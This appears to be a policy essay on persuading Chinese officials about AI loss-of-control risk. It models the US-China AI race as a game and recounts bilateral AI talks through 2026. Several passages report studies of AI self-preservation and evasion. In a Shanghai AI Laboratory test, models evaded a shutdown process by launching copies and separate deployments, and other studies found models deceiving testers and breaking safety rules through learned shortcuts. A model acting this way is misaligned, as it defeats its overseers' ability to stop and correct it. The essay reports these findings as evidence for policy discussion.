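A memo could use cyberattacks to connect the two dangers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from the scientific exchange that Yao and Xue helped to steer, recommends constantly monitoring models with the strongest hacking skills, because they could power agents that attack entirely by themselves. The memo could therefore open with hackers and then explain that the same skills would help a runaway model take over computers and keep control of them. The scientists who met in London in April also used this order.

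Xiao suggests that children's safety and jobs may be the least politically sensitive subjects. Warnings about them would be heard, but would probably lead to more rules for chatbots and more retraining schemes.

### What the Chinese terms suggest

The three central terms of the Western debate all have Chinese translations, but each translation also has an everyday meaning, which an official outside the field may think of first.

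| Term | Everyday use | What an official may take it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| 生存风险 (*shengcun fengxian*), existential risk | A threat to survival, including a company's | A foreign debate about human extinction |
| 失控 (*shikong*), loss of control | A skidding car, an unruly crowd, runaway prices | A failure of management that someone will have to answer for |
| 对齐 (*duiqi*), alignment | Lining up text; in tech companies, getting colleagues to agree | Making a model's answers match approved values |

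The phrase "loss of control" works best for most officials. Xi has used it, and every administrator wants to avoid losing control. But it suggests closer supervision as the solution, while safety researchers worry about systems that behave well only when watched. A writer can fix this by describing the behaviour that worries them. For example, Wasil and Durgin quote a 2024 document in which TC260, the standards committee, urged caution about models able "to deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify".

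The term "alignment" is riskier, because an official who agrees to fund it could in good faith spend the money on content filters. The World Internet Conference's experts have a less foreign-sounding substitute for "existential risk". They write of risks to "humanity's long-term survival and development" and list loss of control, deception and self-replication as the main sources. TC260 used almost the same phrase in September.

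Zhang and colleagues describe AI risk in terms of disaster planning. The four phases in China's Emergency Response Law are prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery. They assign tests for dangerous capabilities, and safeguards that developers commit to in advance, to the first two phases. They define an AI catastrophe as one that could be expected to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which is consistent with the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters.

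An emergency planner can work with this definition without having a view on superintelligence. But the definition also makes the danger sound familiar and survivable. The law is written on the assumption that recovery follows rescue, and there might be no recovery after a permanent loss of control.

### China's interest or humanity's

Chinese texts on AI governance often appeal to humanity. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) speaks of the "common safety and long-term well-being of all humanity". It also calls for a UN-centred system and criticises export controls as a product of zero-sum thinking. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, the Chinese delegate Wu Zhaohui insisted on every country's equal right to develop and use AI, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) interprets as an implicit warning against restrictive rules.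 Chinese counterparts will therefore readily agree with an American who appeals to humanity, but they will probably then raise export controls on chips.

National interest is a better argument for officials, as the Soviet decision on missile defence suggests. Xiao describes one danger that should worry any government. If one country's AI system fails during a crisis, another country may mistake the failure for an attack and retaliate before anyone finds the fault.

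An appeal to "national interest" can backfire because the phrase can also mean winning. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that China's lenient rules may give its AI companies a short-term advantage over Western ones. If a campaigner argues that safety makes China more competitive, officials have a reason to abandon safety whenever it doesn't. An appeal to stability and control avoids this problem and suits the Chinese Communist Party, which cares a great deal about both.

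### Evidence that is hard to dismiss

Foreign experts' opinions are the easiest evidence to dismiss. An official can reply that the experts don't understand China, or that American executives who warn about AI are really advertising it. Warnings from Chinese insiders are harder to ignore, though they are still opinions. Wasil and Durgin quote Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's Great Firewall, who wrote in 2020 that AI systems willing to harm people in defence of their own "right to survive" would bring disaster.

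Tests on American models are more solid, but people can easily take them as evidence against America. According to Xiao, China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model internally. An official who learns that an American model deceived its testers may conclude only that China should use Chinese models.

This excuse fails when a Chinese laboratory finds the same behaviour in Chinese models. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published the broadest tests of this kind. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models: eight Chinese, nine American and one French. The researchers tested them for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between agents.

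Under the laboratory's own framework, no model crossed a red line, the point at which development or release should stop. On cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research, none crossed even the yellow line, which serves as an early warning. Some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for self-replication or deception, and most models reached it for persuasion. For most models, the researchers could not rule out the yellow zone on biological and chemical risks. Newer models had lower safety scores on cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

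In February 2026 the laboratory published an update to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) that covered eight newer Chinese models and five American ones. Liu and colleagues found that a model could become dishonest in unrelated areas when 1 to 5 percent of its additional training data was flawed. Agents that learned from their own past work often picked up shortcuts that broke safety rules, and reminding them of the rules helped only superficially. But when some agents rewrote their own instructions after reading posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, one of the rewrites made other models somewhat better at resisting malicious commands hidden in web pages.

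The update also adds a test of self-replication on the models from the 2025 report. Each model ran as a service on a cluster of computers and was instructed to keep the service available, while an automated process kept reducing the number of running copies. The researchers recorded whether the model noticed, decided to act, started new copies and set up a separate deployment that the process would not reduce. DeepSeek-V3 took this last step in 50 percent of runs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 70 percent, or 40 percent with extended thinking. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B started new copies in 80 percent of runs but never set up a separate deployment.

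An engineer would object that the researchers told the models to keep the service going, so the test shows what the models can do more than what they are inclined to do. An official looking for reassurance could also point out that no model crossed a red line in 2025. That result is out of date, at least for cyberattacks, because Kimi K3 completed an entire simulated attack a year later.

Other Chinese institutions have begun similar work. Zhang and colleagues report that CAICT, the academy that helps set technical standards, tested 15 code-writing models from three Chinese developers and rated two as high risk. One of CAICT's concerns was how often amateurs could get complete attack code. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of frontier-risk tests that Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing has produced.

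Reports with Chinese co-authors are also hard to reject as foreign. A researcher from Concordia AI helped write the International AI Safety Report, and Xiao uses its three risk categories as an agenda for the government talks. Two more reports with Chinese co-authors appeared in November 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) has five authors from Concordia AI and three from Z.AI, a Chinese developer that grew out of Tsinghua. Because Z.AI builds models, critics can't dismiss the framework as the work of people who have never built one.

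The other is the World Internet Conference's report, which Zeng led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. Its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Tencent and CAICT. To guard against harms that would be hard to reverse, they recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before release, setting thresholds in advance and keeping a way to shut the system down. Fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries they assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

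Having so many co-authors makes a report credible but also cautious. This one includes a disclaimer that it does not represent the position of any individual, institution or country, so an official can praise it without accepting anything in it.

Chinese tests of Chinese models are the strongest evidence available, and joint reports help mainly by making those tests safe to cite. Neither proves that a catastrophe is coming. The Singapore Consensus describes the assessment of loss-of-control risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". A campaigner who claims more than the evidence supports will lose the argument once an official checks the claim with an engineer.

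### One warning for three readers

Suppose a Chinese scientist wants to use the self-replication test to warn three people about AI agents that nobody can stop. For an adviser to a Politburo member, the scientist might write:

> In tests by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, some Chinese and American models told to keep a service running moved it out of reach of a process that was shutting it down. An agent that did this inside a bank or a power company could cause serious disorder. The General Secretary has said that AI must always remain under human control. The national standard for agents, now being drafted, could require proof that operators can stop them.

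An engineer at the industry ministry needs something else:

DeepSeek-V3 set up a separate deployment in 50 percent of runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 70 percent and Qwen-2.5-72B in none. All three models are more than a year old, and their instructions rewarded staying online. We propose repeating the test on current models with an explicit order to accept shutdown and counting how often each disobeys.

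A newspaper reader might get this:

> Imagine you ask an AI assistant to keep your shop's website running, and later you try to switch the assistant off. In laboratory tests, some AI systems in a similar position started up again somewhere else. They did this to carry out the task, not out of anger or fear. Someone should check that we can switch such systems off before we let them run a hospital.

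The version for the adviser is short because the adviser has to pass it on, and it ends with a request that a leader could approve in the margin. Xi's words show that the subject is politically safe. The scientist leaves out the companies' names because criticising DeepSeek could start an argument with people who see it as a national champion. The scientist also leaves out extinction, which would raise the standard of proof without changing the request.

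The message to the engineer includes names and numbers and admits weaknesses, because engineers would find the weaknesses anyway and trust the scientist less for hiding them. The proposed test also gives the ministry its own result, which is harder to dismiss than anyone else's. The message to the newspaper reader describes a familiar situation and makes a modest demand. It doesn't call on readers to organise, because censors would probably delete such a call.

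All three versions mention that the models had orders to keep the service running. Leaving this out would make the story more frightening, but the adviser might well show the memo to the engineer. None of the versions describes how powerful such a system might become.

### Does a warning tell Beijing to hurry?

A system strong enough to overpower humanity could presumably also defeat a rival army. A government warned about such a system may therefore conclude that it must build one first. On this view, campaigners who describe AI as overwhelmingly powerful help start the arms race they fear.

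People who make this argument can point to AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that plays the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, in a match that Beijing kept off live broadcasts, according to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017). On 20 July 2017 the State Council issued a national plan that aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 (translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017).

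In *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee points out that the plan came less than two months after Ke's defeat. The best evidence that the matches mattered comes from two professors who advised the Chinese government on AI. According to CNAS (2017), an American security think tank, they told the New York Times that the games had spurred politicians to invest. The professors were well placed to know, but these are only two people's impressions.

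Ke's defeat is unlikely to have caused the plan. Officials completed it on 8 July, six weeks after the match, according to a translation of the State Council's *A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). A national strategy with targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030 normally takes much longer to write. The premier had already promised support for AI in his annual report that March, and several ministries had issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016.

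Lee Sedol's defeat came before all of these, so it could have contributed, but there were other reasons for a plan. The White House published its own AI strategy in October 2016, and New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) notes that Chinese tech giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set its targets. A later briefing, in DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, opens by describing a coming industrial transformation and listing countries with AI strategies. The 2016 match probably made Chinese leaders pay attention sooner, but they would almost certainly have adopted a similar plan without it.

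AlphaGo is also a poor comparison for a warning, because it played Go as its makers intended and nobody had to worry about switching it off. The matches suggest that a government may invest when it sees a foreign rival's AI succeed, which is different from hearing that nobody could control that AI.

Defenders of warnings can add that Beijing already knows AI is powerful. It has had a national plan for nine years, and Alibaba is planning models with up to ten trillion parameters. Another warning about power would change little, but some officials might learn something new from a warning about control. This reply is weaker for specific claims, such as the claim that the first country to build self-improving AI would gain a permanent lead, because an official who had never considered that might well want to speed up.

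For this reason, a campaigner should stress how hard the system would be to control and mention its power only as much as necessary. A country gains nothing by being the first to build a system that nobody can control.

Some comparisons undermine this message. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, whom Wasil and Durgin quote, has compared AI to nuclear technology and said humanity might have been better off without discovering uranium. But a Chinese official could just as easily remember that China tested its own bomb in 1964 and became safer and more respected.

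Stressing control may also fail to persuade an official who believes that Chinese engineers will solve the problem before the Americans do. The Shanghai results help counter this belief, since models from both countries escaped in the same test. But some Qwen models never escaped, and an optimist could take this as proof that careful training works.

Campaigners also cannot limit a message to one audience. Americans who want a bigger AI budget often tell Congress that whoever leads in AI will lead the world. People in Beijing read those speeches too, which makes it harder to persuade them with a careful memo about being able to shut AI down.

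### What experiments on AI warnings have found

No published experiment appears to have tested warnings about catastrophic AI risk on Chinese participants. The largest relevant study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

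The headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that these headlines reduced concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe throughout. This is mildly encouraging for campaigners, although a small change measured just after reading may not last.

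Belief is easier to change than behaviour. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk ranked last in every demographic group. If Chinese readers reacted similarly, the most popular campaign would be about harms that Beijing already regulates.

Another experiment, *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, had a more hopeful result. Its 993 respondents initially thought that AI tools improved quantitative skills. Those who received information about the risks came to believe that unrestricted use would weaken these skills in the long run. They wanted the tools as much as before, but became more supportive of restrictions that would apply to everyone. Governments may respond differently from parents, but if a warning had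 the same effect on officials, they would be more willing to accept a joint limit but no more willing to slow down alone.

Experiments have tested how Chinese participants respond to everyday AI risks. In *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave Chinese internet users scenarios about social harm, ethical conflict and personal loss, including the loss of a job or private data. All three made people less willing to accept generative AI, and personal loss had the strongest effect. People with less confidence in regulators reacted more strongly to the risks. Since most Chinese people trust the state to manage AI, a warning might affect them less than it would a more suspicious public.

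Researchers have also tested alarming accounts of genetically modified food in China and asked readers whether the government should promote or ban it (*How risk communication affects public trust in government*). A similar experiment on AI could give some Chinese public policy students a text about how powerful an AI system is and others a text about how hard it is to control. Researchers would then ask both groups how much China should spend on AI, and whether it should accept a limit that also applied to the United States.

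## Whether shared concern changes the logic of a race

China's leaders may keep racing even if warnings convince them that an AI race could end in catastrophe. If American companies kept going, a Chinese slowdown would remove only part of the danger, and China would fall further behind. How greater concern affects Chinese policy therefore depends on what Beijing expects Washington to do.

### A model with two states

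In a simple model, two states each choose either to race or to show restraint. Without a catastrophe, a state that races alone gets 10 and the other gets 0. Each gets 6 if both show restraint, and 4 if both race, because they spend more and neither pulls ahead. In a catastrophe both get −50, whoever caused it. The probability of catastrophe is p₁ if one state races, p₂ if both do, and zero if neither does. The model can show which beliefs would have to change before governments had reason to act differently, but it can't predict what they will do because the payoffs are made up.

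If its rival shows restraint, a state gets 6 for doing the same. Racing gives it 10 with probability 1 − p₁ and −50 with probability p₁, for an expected value of 10 − 60p₁. Restraint is better when 6 > 10 − 60p₁, which means p₁ must be above 4/60, or about 6.7 percent.

If the rival races, a state can no longer remove the danger by holding back. Restraint is then worth −50p₁ on average and racing is worth 4 − 54p₂, so restraint is the better choice only when 54p₂ > 4 + 50p₁. The choice therefore depends on how much danger the state's own racing would add. If a single racer is enough to cause all of the danger, p₂ equals p₁, and no probability below 100 percent meets the condition. In that case, even a government terrified of AI could have no reason to slow down alone.

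### From a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game

The table shows what a state can expect on average at three levels of danger.

| p₁ and p₂ | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 4% | 6 | 8.8 | −1 | 1.84 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 10% and 15% | 6 | 4 | −5 | −4.1 | Do what the rival does |
| 10% and 20% | 6 | 4 | −5 | −6.8 | Restrain, whatever the rival does |

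At 2 and 4 percent, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* observes that people usually have this game in mind when they say America can't stop because China won't. Each state has little reason to trust the other's promise to stop, because the other would gain by breaking it.

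At 10 and 15 percent, the same states are in an assurance game, which some writers call a trust dilemma or a coordination game. A state that expects its rival to hold back has no reason to race, since racing alone would bring it 4 instead of 6, but it will race if it expects its rival to. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what the states expect of each other.

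The necessary trust can be modest. At 10 and 15 percent, restraint is the better choice for a state that thinks its rival is at least 31 percent likely to show restraint. At 8 and 12 percent, the threshold is 66 percent. Further concern therefore makes an agreement easier to keep even after the dilemma has become an assurance game.

At 10 and 20 percent, restraint is best whatever the other state does.

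So concern can change the logic of a race, as the third premise requires, but not gradually. A campaign that raised a government's estimate of p₁ from 2 to 5 percent would more than double its concern but still leave it in the prisoner's dilemma.

### When only China is worried

Now suppose that China believes the probabilities are 10 and 15 percent, while the United States believes they are 2 and 4 percent. The United States races because, by its own estimate, racing is better whatever China does. China knows this, and its best reply is to race too. Both states therefore race, as they would have if nobody had warned China.

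The warning would still have achieved something. Both governments would prefer mutual restraint to this outcome, so they have a reason to negotiate, and China would now keep its side of a bargain as long as it trusted the United States to do the same. Only the United States would still be tempted to cheat, so an agreement would need to monitor one government instead of the two it would have to monitor if neither were worried.

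Much stronger concern in China would have a different effect. If Beijing put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent with one side racing and 20 percent with both, it would hold back without an agreement, even though Washington raced. By China's estimate, this would halve the chance of catastrophe. But by Washington's estimate, the United States would get 8.8, more than the 6 from a mutual agreement, so it would have less reason to sign one.

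Concern on one side is therefore not enough to stop the race, and even the concerned side will hold back only if its concern is very strong. Persuading Washington matters at least as much as persuading Beijing. Persuading both may still not be enough, because each government also has to know what the other believes. If both accepted the 10 and 15 percent figures but each saw only a one-in-four chance that the other would hold back, both would race. Beijing must also think that Washington knows about Beijing's concern, since otherwise it will expect the Americans to race out of mistrust.

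The ambiguity of official Chinese statements about AI risk makes this harder, since a private conviction in Beijing does nothing to reassure Washington.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this kind of doubt. In its model, two companies develop a technology that might destroy both, and each suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. If trust is low, rational companies race until disaster comes. If trust is moderate, they may stop at once or race until disaster, and if it is high, they will very probably stop. Learning of a rival's decision sooner usually helps, but it can also tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh note that the model may also apply to the United States and China. Many Chinese observers believe that America's core strategy is to contain their country, which is close to believing that America will never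 stop.

### Fear of being left behind

The American political scientist Robert Jervis described the general problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He assumed that states have no government above them and can't be sure of each other's intentions. Under those conditions, what one state does to feel safer makes others feel less safe, even if nobody wants a war. The problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and when offensive weapons look like defensive ones. AI fits the second condition well, because a model that finds security flaws in software can help people fix them or exploit them.

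Jervis also argued that states cooperate more readily if mutual restraint brings them more, if they expect others to cooperate, or if they lose less by being the only one to hold back. If restraining alone is worth 2 instead of 0 in the two-state model, then at risks of 10 and 15 percent a state should restrain whatever its rival does. Even if the rival races, the state can expect −3.2 from restraint and −4.1 from racing. Making defeat less harmful therefore has the same effect on the state's choice as raising p₂ to 20 percent.

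Easing Beijing's worries about what the United States would do with a lead is an alternative to warning people about AI. It might make restraint easier for Beijing even if its opinion of the technology stayed the same.

The closest published model to the two-state model is in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from RAND, an American research organisation. It assumes that exactly one of two countries will build human-level AI first, and that both know the same facts. Each country chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. The winner's payoff is A and the loser's is B, and if either country accelerates, c is subtracted from both payoffs. If one country keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is below one half.

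The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and in an assurance game if it is smaller, where A is the value of winning, B is the value of losing, x is the slower country's chance of winning, and c is the shared cost of racing. For example, if A is 10, B is 4, and x is 0.3, the dilemma becomes an assurance game once c exceeds 1.2. But however high c is, racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, because the model assumes that one accelerating country causes the whole shared cost. If that assumption is right, no campaign could frighten China into stopping while its rival races.

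Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each year until human-level AI arrives. The threat of future retaliation can then keep both at the normal pace, as long as cooperating brings higher steady gains than racing. This works best while human-level AI is unlikely to arrive soon, because retaliation comes too late for a country that has already lost.

### When better information makes a race more dangerous

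Trust may depend on knowing more about a rival, but that knowledge may also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between several teams that differ in ability, each of which chooses how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest team always wins, and only the winner's safety level affects the chance of disaster. When the teams were bitter enough rivals, the race was more dangerous if everyone knew everyone's ability than if each team knew only its own.

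In this model, a leader can use its lead to be safer. When hostility between teams is at its maximum, a team whose lead is 90 percent of the speed it would lose by being fully safe can be 90 percent safe. If its lead is only 10 percent of that loss, it cuts safety to 10 percent and runs a 90 percent risk of disaster. When information is public, close rivals can see how close they are. Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead follows the same logic.

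Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the fastest team always wins. In their model two states compete, and the weaker one can win by luck. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead makes winning very likely, and find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. Public knowledge of both states' abilities is riskier than secrecy only in very decisive races between hostile states. In their main example, openness becomes riskier at about the point where a lead equal to half of what a state gives up for full safety brings a 95 percent chance of winning. In less decisive races openness is safer, because states that see a wide gap compete less.

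Their historical cases illustrate how secrecy can also go wrong. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles fast, and by 1961 it had 40 and discovered that the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik had shown the opposite danger, because public proof that the rivals were close made Washington speed up its own programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

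These results concern knowledge of who is ahead, whereas the assurance game requires knowledge of what a rival fears and intends. A government can reveal its fears and intentions without showing who is ahead. The two countries would learn more about each other's fears from a joint study of how models escape control, while a joint ranking of their models might only show them how close the race was. The results are also another reason not to tell Chinese officials that whoever builds superintelligence first will win everything, because people who believe this will expect the race to be decisive.

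### Whether a race to superintelligence defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that the winner of a race to superintelligence would take everything, and argue that this should make states stop racing. They assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly all mental tasks, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. They also assume that governments know this and care above all about survival. The case for an American race requires both assumptions.

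If both are true, a rival that sees the United States close to winning has a reason to attack American data centres. A system that could defeat every army would also be fatal to its owner if it escaped. A decisive advantage probably requires very fast improvement, since slow improvement would give rivals time to catch up, and that speed leaves engineers little time to keep control. Even if the winner kept control, a few people would have enough power to overthrow their own government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

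Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will. They therefore think an agreement could survive even if checks on compliance were quite imperfect.

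Another example in the same paper is much less encouraging. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If Washington considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it should build the system. Stopping would make sense only if it were more than 90 percent sure of Chinese restraint. Katzke and Futerman would reply that racing also risks war, so the true danger is well above 10 percent.

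The disagreement depends on how leaders compare catastrophe with defeat, and warnings about AI address only catastrophe. A Chinese leader who considers American domination as bad as extinction could accept every safety argument and still refuse to stop. Katzke and Futerman's argument also covers only superintelligence. They think arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart. Chinese plans treat AI mainly as a source of growth, and a government that doesn't expect superintelligence has little reason to fear a race towards it.

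### Governments are not single players

Neither China nor the United States has a single estimate of p₁. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this problem in its two-state model. American parties compete for power every few years, so a president may prefer a quick success to a safer country a decade later. In China, the cyberspace regulator may fear loss of control while the planning commission wants more data centres.

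The model is still useful despite this objection, but the audience for a warning is narrower. The beliefs that matter are those of people who can order restraint and sustain it. In China that ultimately means Xi, so persuading a hundred professors matters only if they persuade him. In the United States, the president can promise restraint, but Beijing can't be sure the next president will continue it.

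Companies, not governments, do most of the racing. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide these companies. That assumption is more realistic for China, where Tencent and Moonshot weakened their models' cyber functions in response to draft rules. Neither government has yet shown that it can make its companies stop training stronger models.

Companies might restrain themselves for selfish reasons. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that care only about profit. Each can speed up or pause at any time, and the risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits grows as the best model moves further ahead of safety research. At low risk, both companies race. At medium risk, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, and at high risk, only keeping pace is stable. These ranges closely match the three cases in the two-state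 model, although here the companies can respond to each other over time and no government intervenes. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies hide their strongest models for a while before releasing them, as American companies often do.

The heads of some leading companies describe their situation as an assurance game. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed. These statements are weak evidence, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also like its competitors to pause and loses nothing by saying so.

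### Nobody knows the probabilities

Governments know the risks far less precisely than the model's percentages suggest. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if a state races, based partly on surveys of AI researchers, but those researchers disagree widely and have never observed such a catastrophe. The result also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. If each state's loss were 500 instead of 50, restraint would be the best choice whatever China did, even under the unworried American estimate of 2 and 4 percent.

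However, a government only needs to judge whether the probability is above or below a threshold, not know its exact value. Uncertainty also doesn't always encourage racing. Roussel and colleagues find that states are more willing to pause when they doubt whether superintelligence is possible or who would develop it first. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the race is safest when states don't even know their own ability.

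Uncertainty about where the danger begins is more harmful. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites climate experiments in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a catastrophe. When they didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed even among players who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate, because each expected the others to give too little. If this applies to AI, telling both governments that a catastrophe is possible will help less than giving them a common sign that it is close, such as a test result that both accept as a reason to stop.

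### What a state that is behind would gain

China has a further reason to break a joint pause, because it is behind and a secret project might put it in the lead. If mutual restraint is worth only 4 to the state that is behind in the two-state model, that state will keep an agreement only when it thinks p₁ is above 10 percent, compared with 6.7 percent before.

Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result with a model in which the stronger state is more likely to win and racing improves either state's chances. In one case, which they call "subversion", the leader pauses out of fear and the laggard races to overtake it. If the leader would win 88 percent of races between equally cautious states and the winner takes everything, their formulas imply that the leader will pause, even against a racing rival, once it considers a catastrophe about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The laggard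 will keep racing until its own ratio reaches about 3.6. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so this case against their preferred policy deserves attention.

Evidence from people weakly supports the same conclusion. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a player's position in a short laboratory race, but the finding came from exploratory analysis, and the risk fell only on the player who took it. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that the relationship between rivals also matters. If hostility is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

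Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, sees a recent parallel in nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind. China may also regard proposals to restrict AI as a hidden way to contain it. Some American hawks go further and expect Beijing to draw out negotiations to avoid making concessions.

If they are right, China would have to fear AI more than the United States does before it would keep to the same pause. That supports raising awareness in China, but it also supports capping AI capabilities above the American frontier instead of freezing development. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes a similar restraint, in which the leading company waits while the one behind keeps developing, because only the most advanced model creates danger. The United States would lose its lead under such a cap, and would accept that only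 if it, too, feared the next step in AI development more than it feared China catching up.

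## What the United States and China have agreed so far

In their agreements on AI so far, the United States and China have affirmed human control over nuclear weapons, started a dialogue and promised a channel for warning each other of incidents. None of these agreements limits what a company in either country may build. Most of them come from statements that each government published separately, while the broadest promise, on military AI, comes from a television interview.

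### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese one.

According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the American delegation brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese delegation brought foreign-policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift export controls. The Asia Society analysts think the Americans also relied too much on generalists. Both accounts could be right, since a White House aide and a diplomat led the American experts. The governments issued no joint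 statement. In separate accounts, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions.

Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, which makes it the firmest commitment on AI between the two countries so far. The commitment is narrow, because an officer could still rely on an AI system's warning of incoming missiles as long as a person gave the order to retaliate. It also required no change from the United States, which had already adopted the same policy in 2022.

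Concordia AI treats the Lima commitment as a result of the Geneva talks, although the Chinese diplomats there seem to have been more interested in chips. Its newsletter also quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, who thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He wants the two governments to work out more detailed red lines and bring Britain, France and Russia into the commitment.

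Biden left office two months after Lima, and the governments did not formally discuss AI risk again until 2026.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Afterwards the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to establish a dialogue between their governments. It gave no agenda or list of participants.

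Nearly everything else publicly known about this agreement comes from Bessent. He called "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements, alongside trade and investment, and expected talks to start within four to eight weeks. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that he also wanted to write American best practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". China had not announced anything of the kind. Before the summit, its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off. That could cover much more than Bessent's stated aim of keeping models away from terrorists.

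Beijing never confirmed Bessent's timetable, and the talks began after 18 weeks.

### A first round inside the trade talks

China and the United States held the first round of their AI dialogue in the United States on 20 September 2026, during their eighth round of trade consultations. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese newspaper group UDN, reports that He Lifeng and Bessent co-chaired the dialogue. Their teams discussed the potential risks and public benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for major incidents.

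The official accounts add little. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the consultations candid, in-depth and constructive. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports a briefing by a commerce ministry spokesperson, who mentioned the AI dialogue in one sentence after a longer list of results on tariffs, a trade council, an investment council and the trade truce. Neither the spokesperson nor UDN named any AI specialist among the participants.

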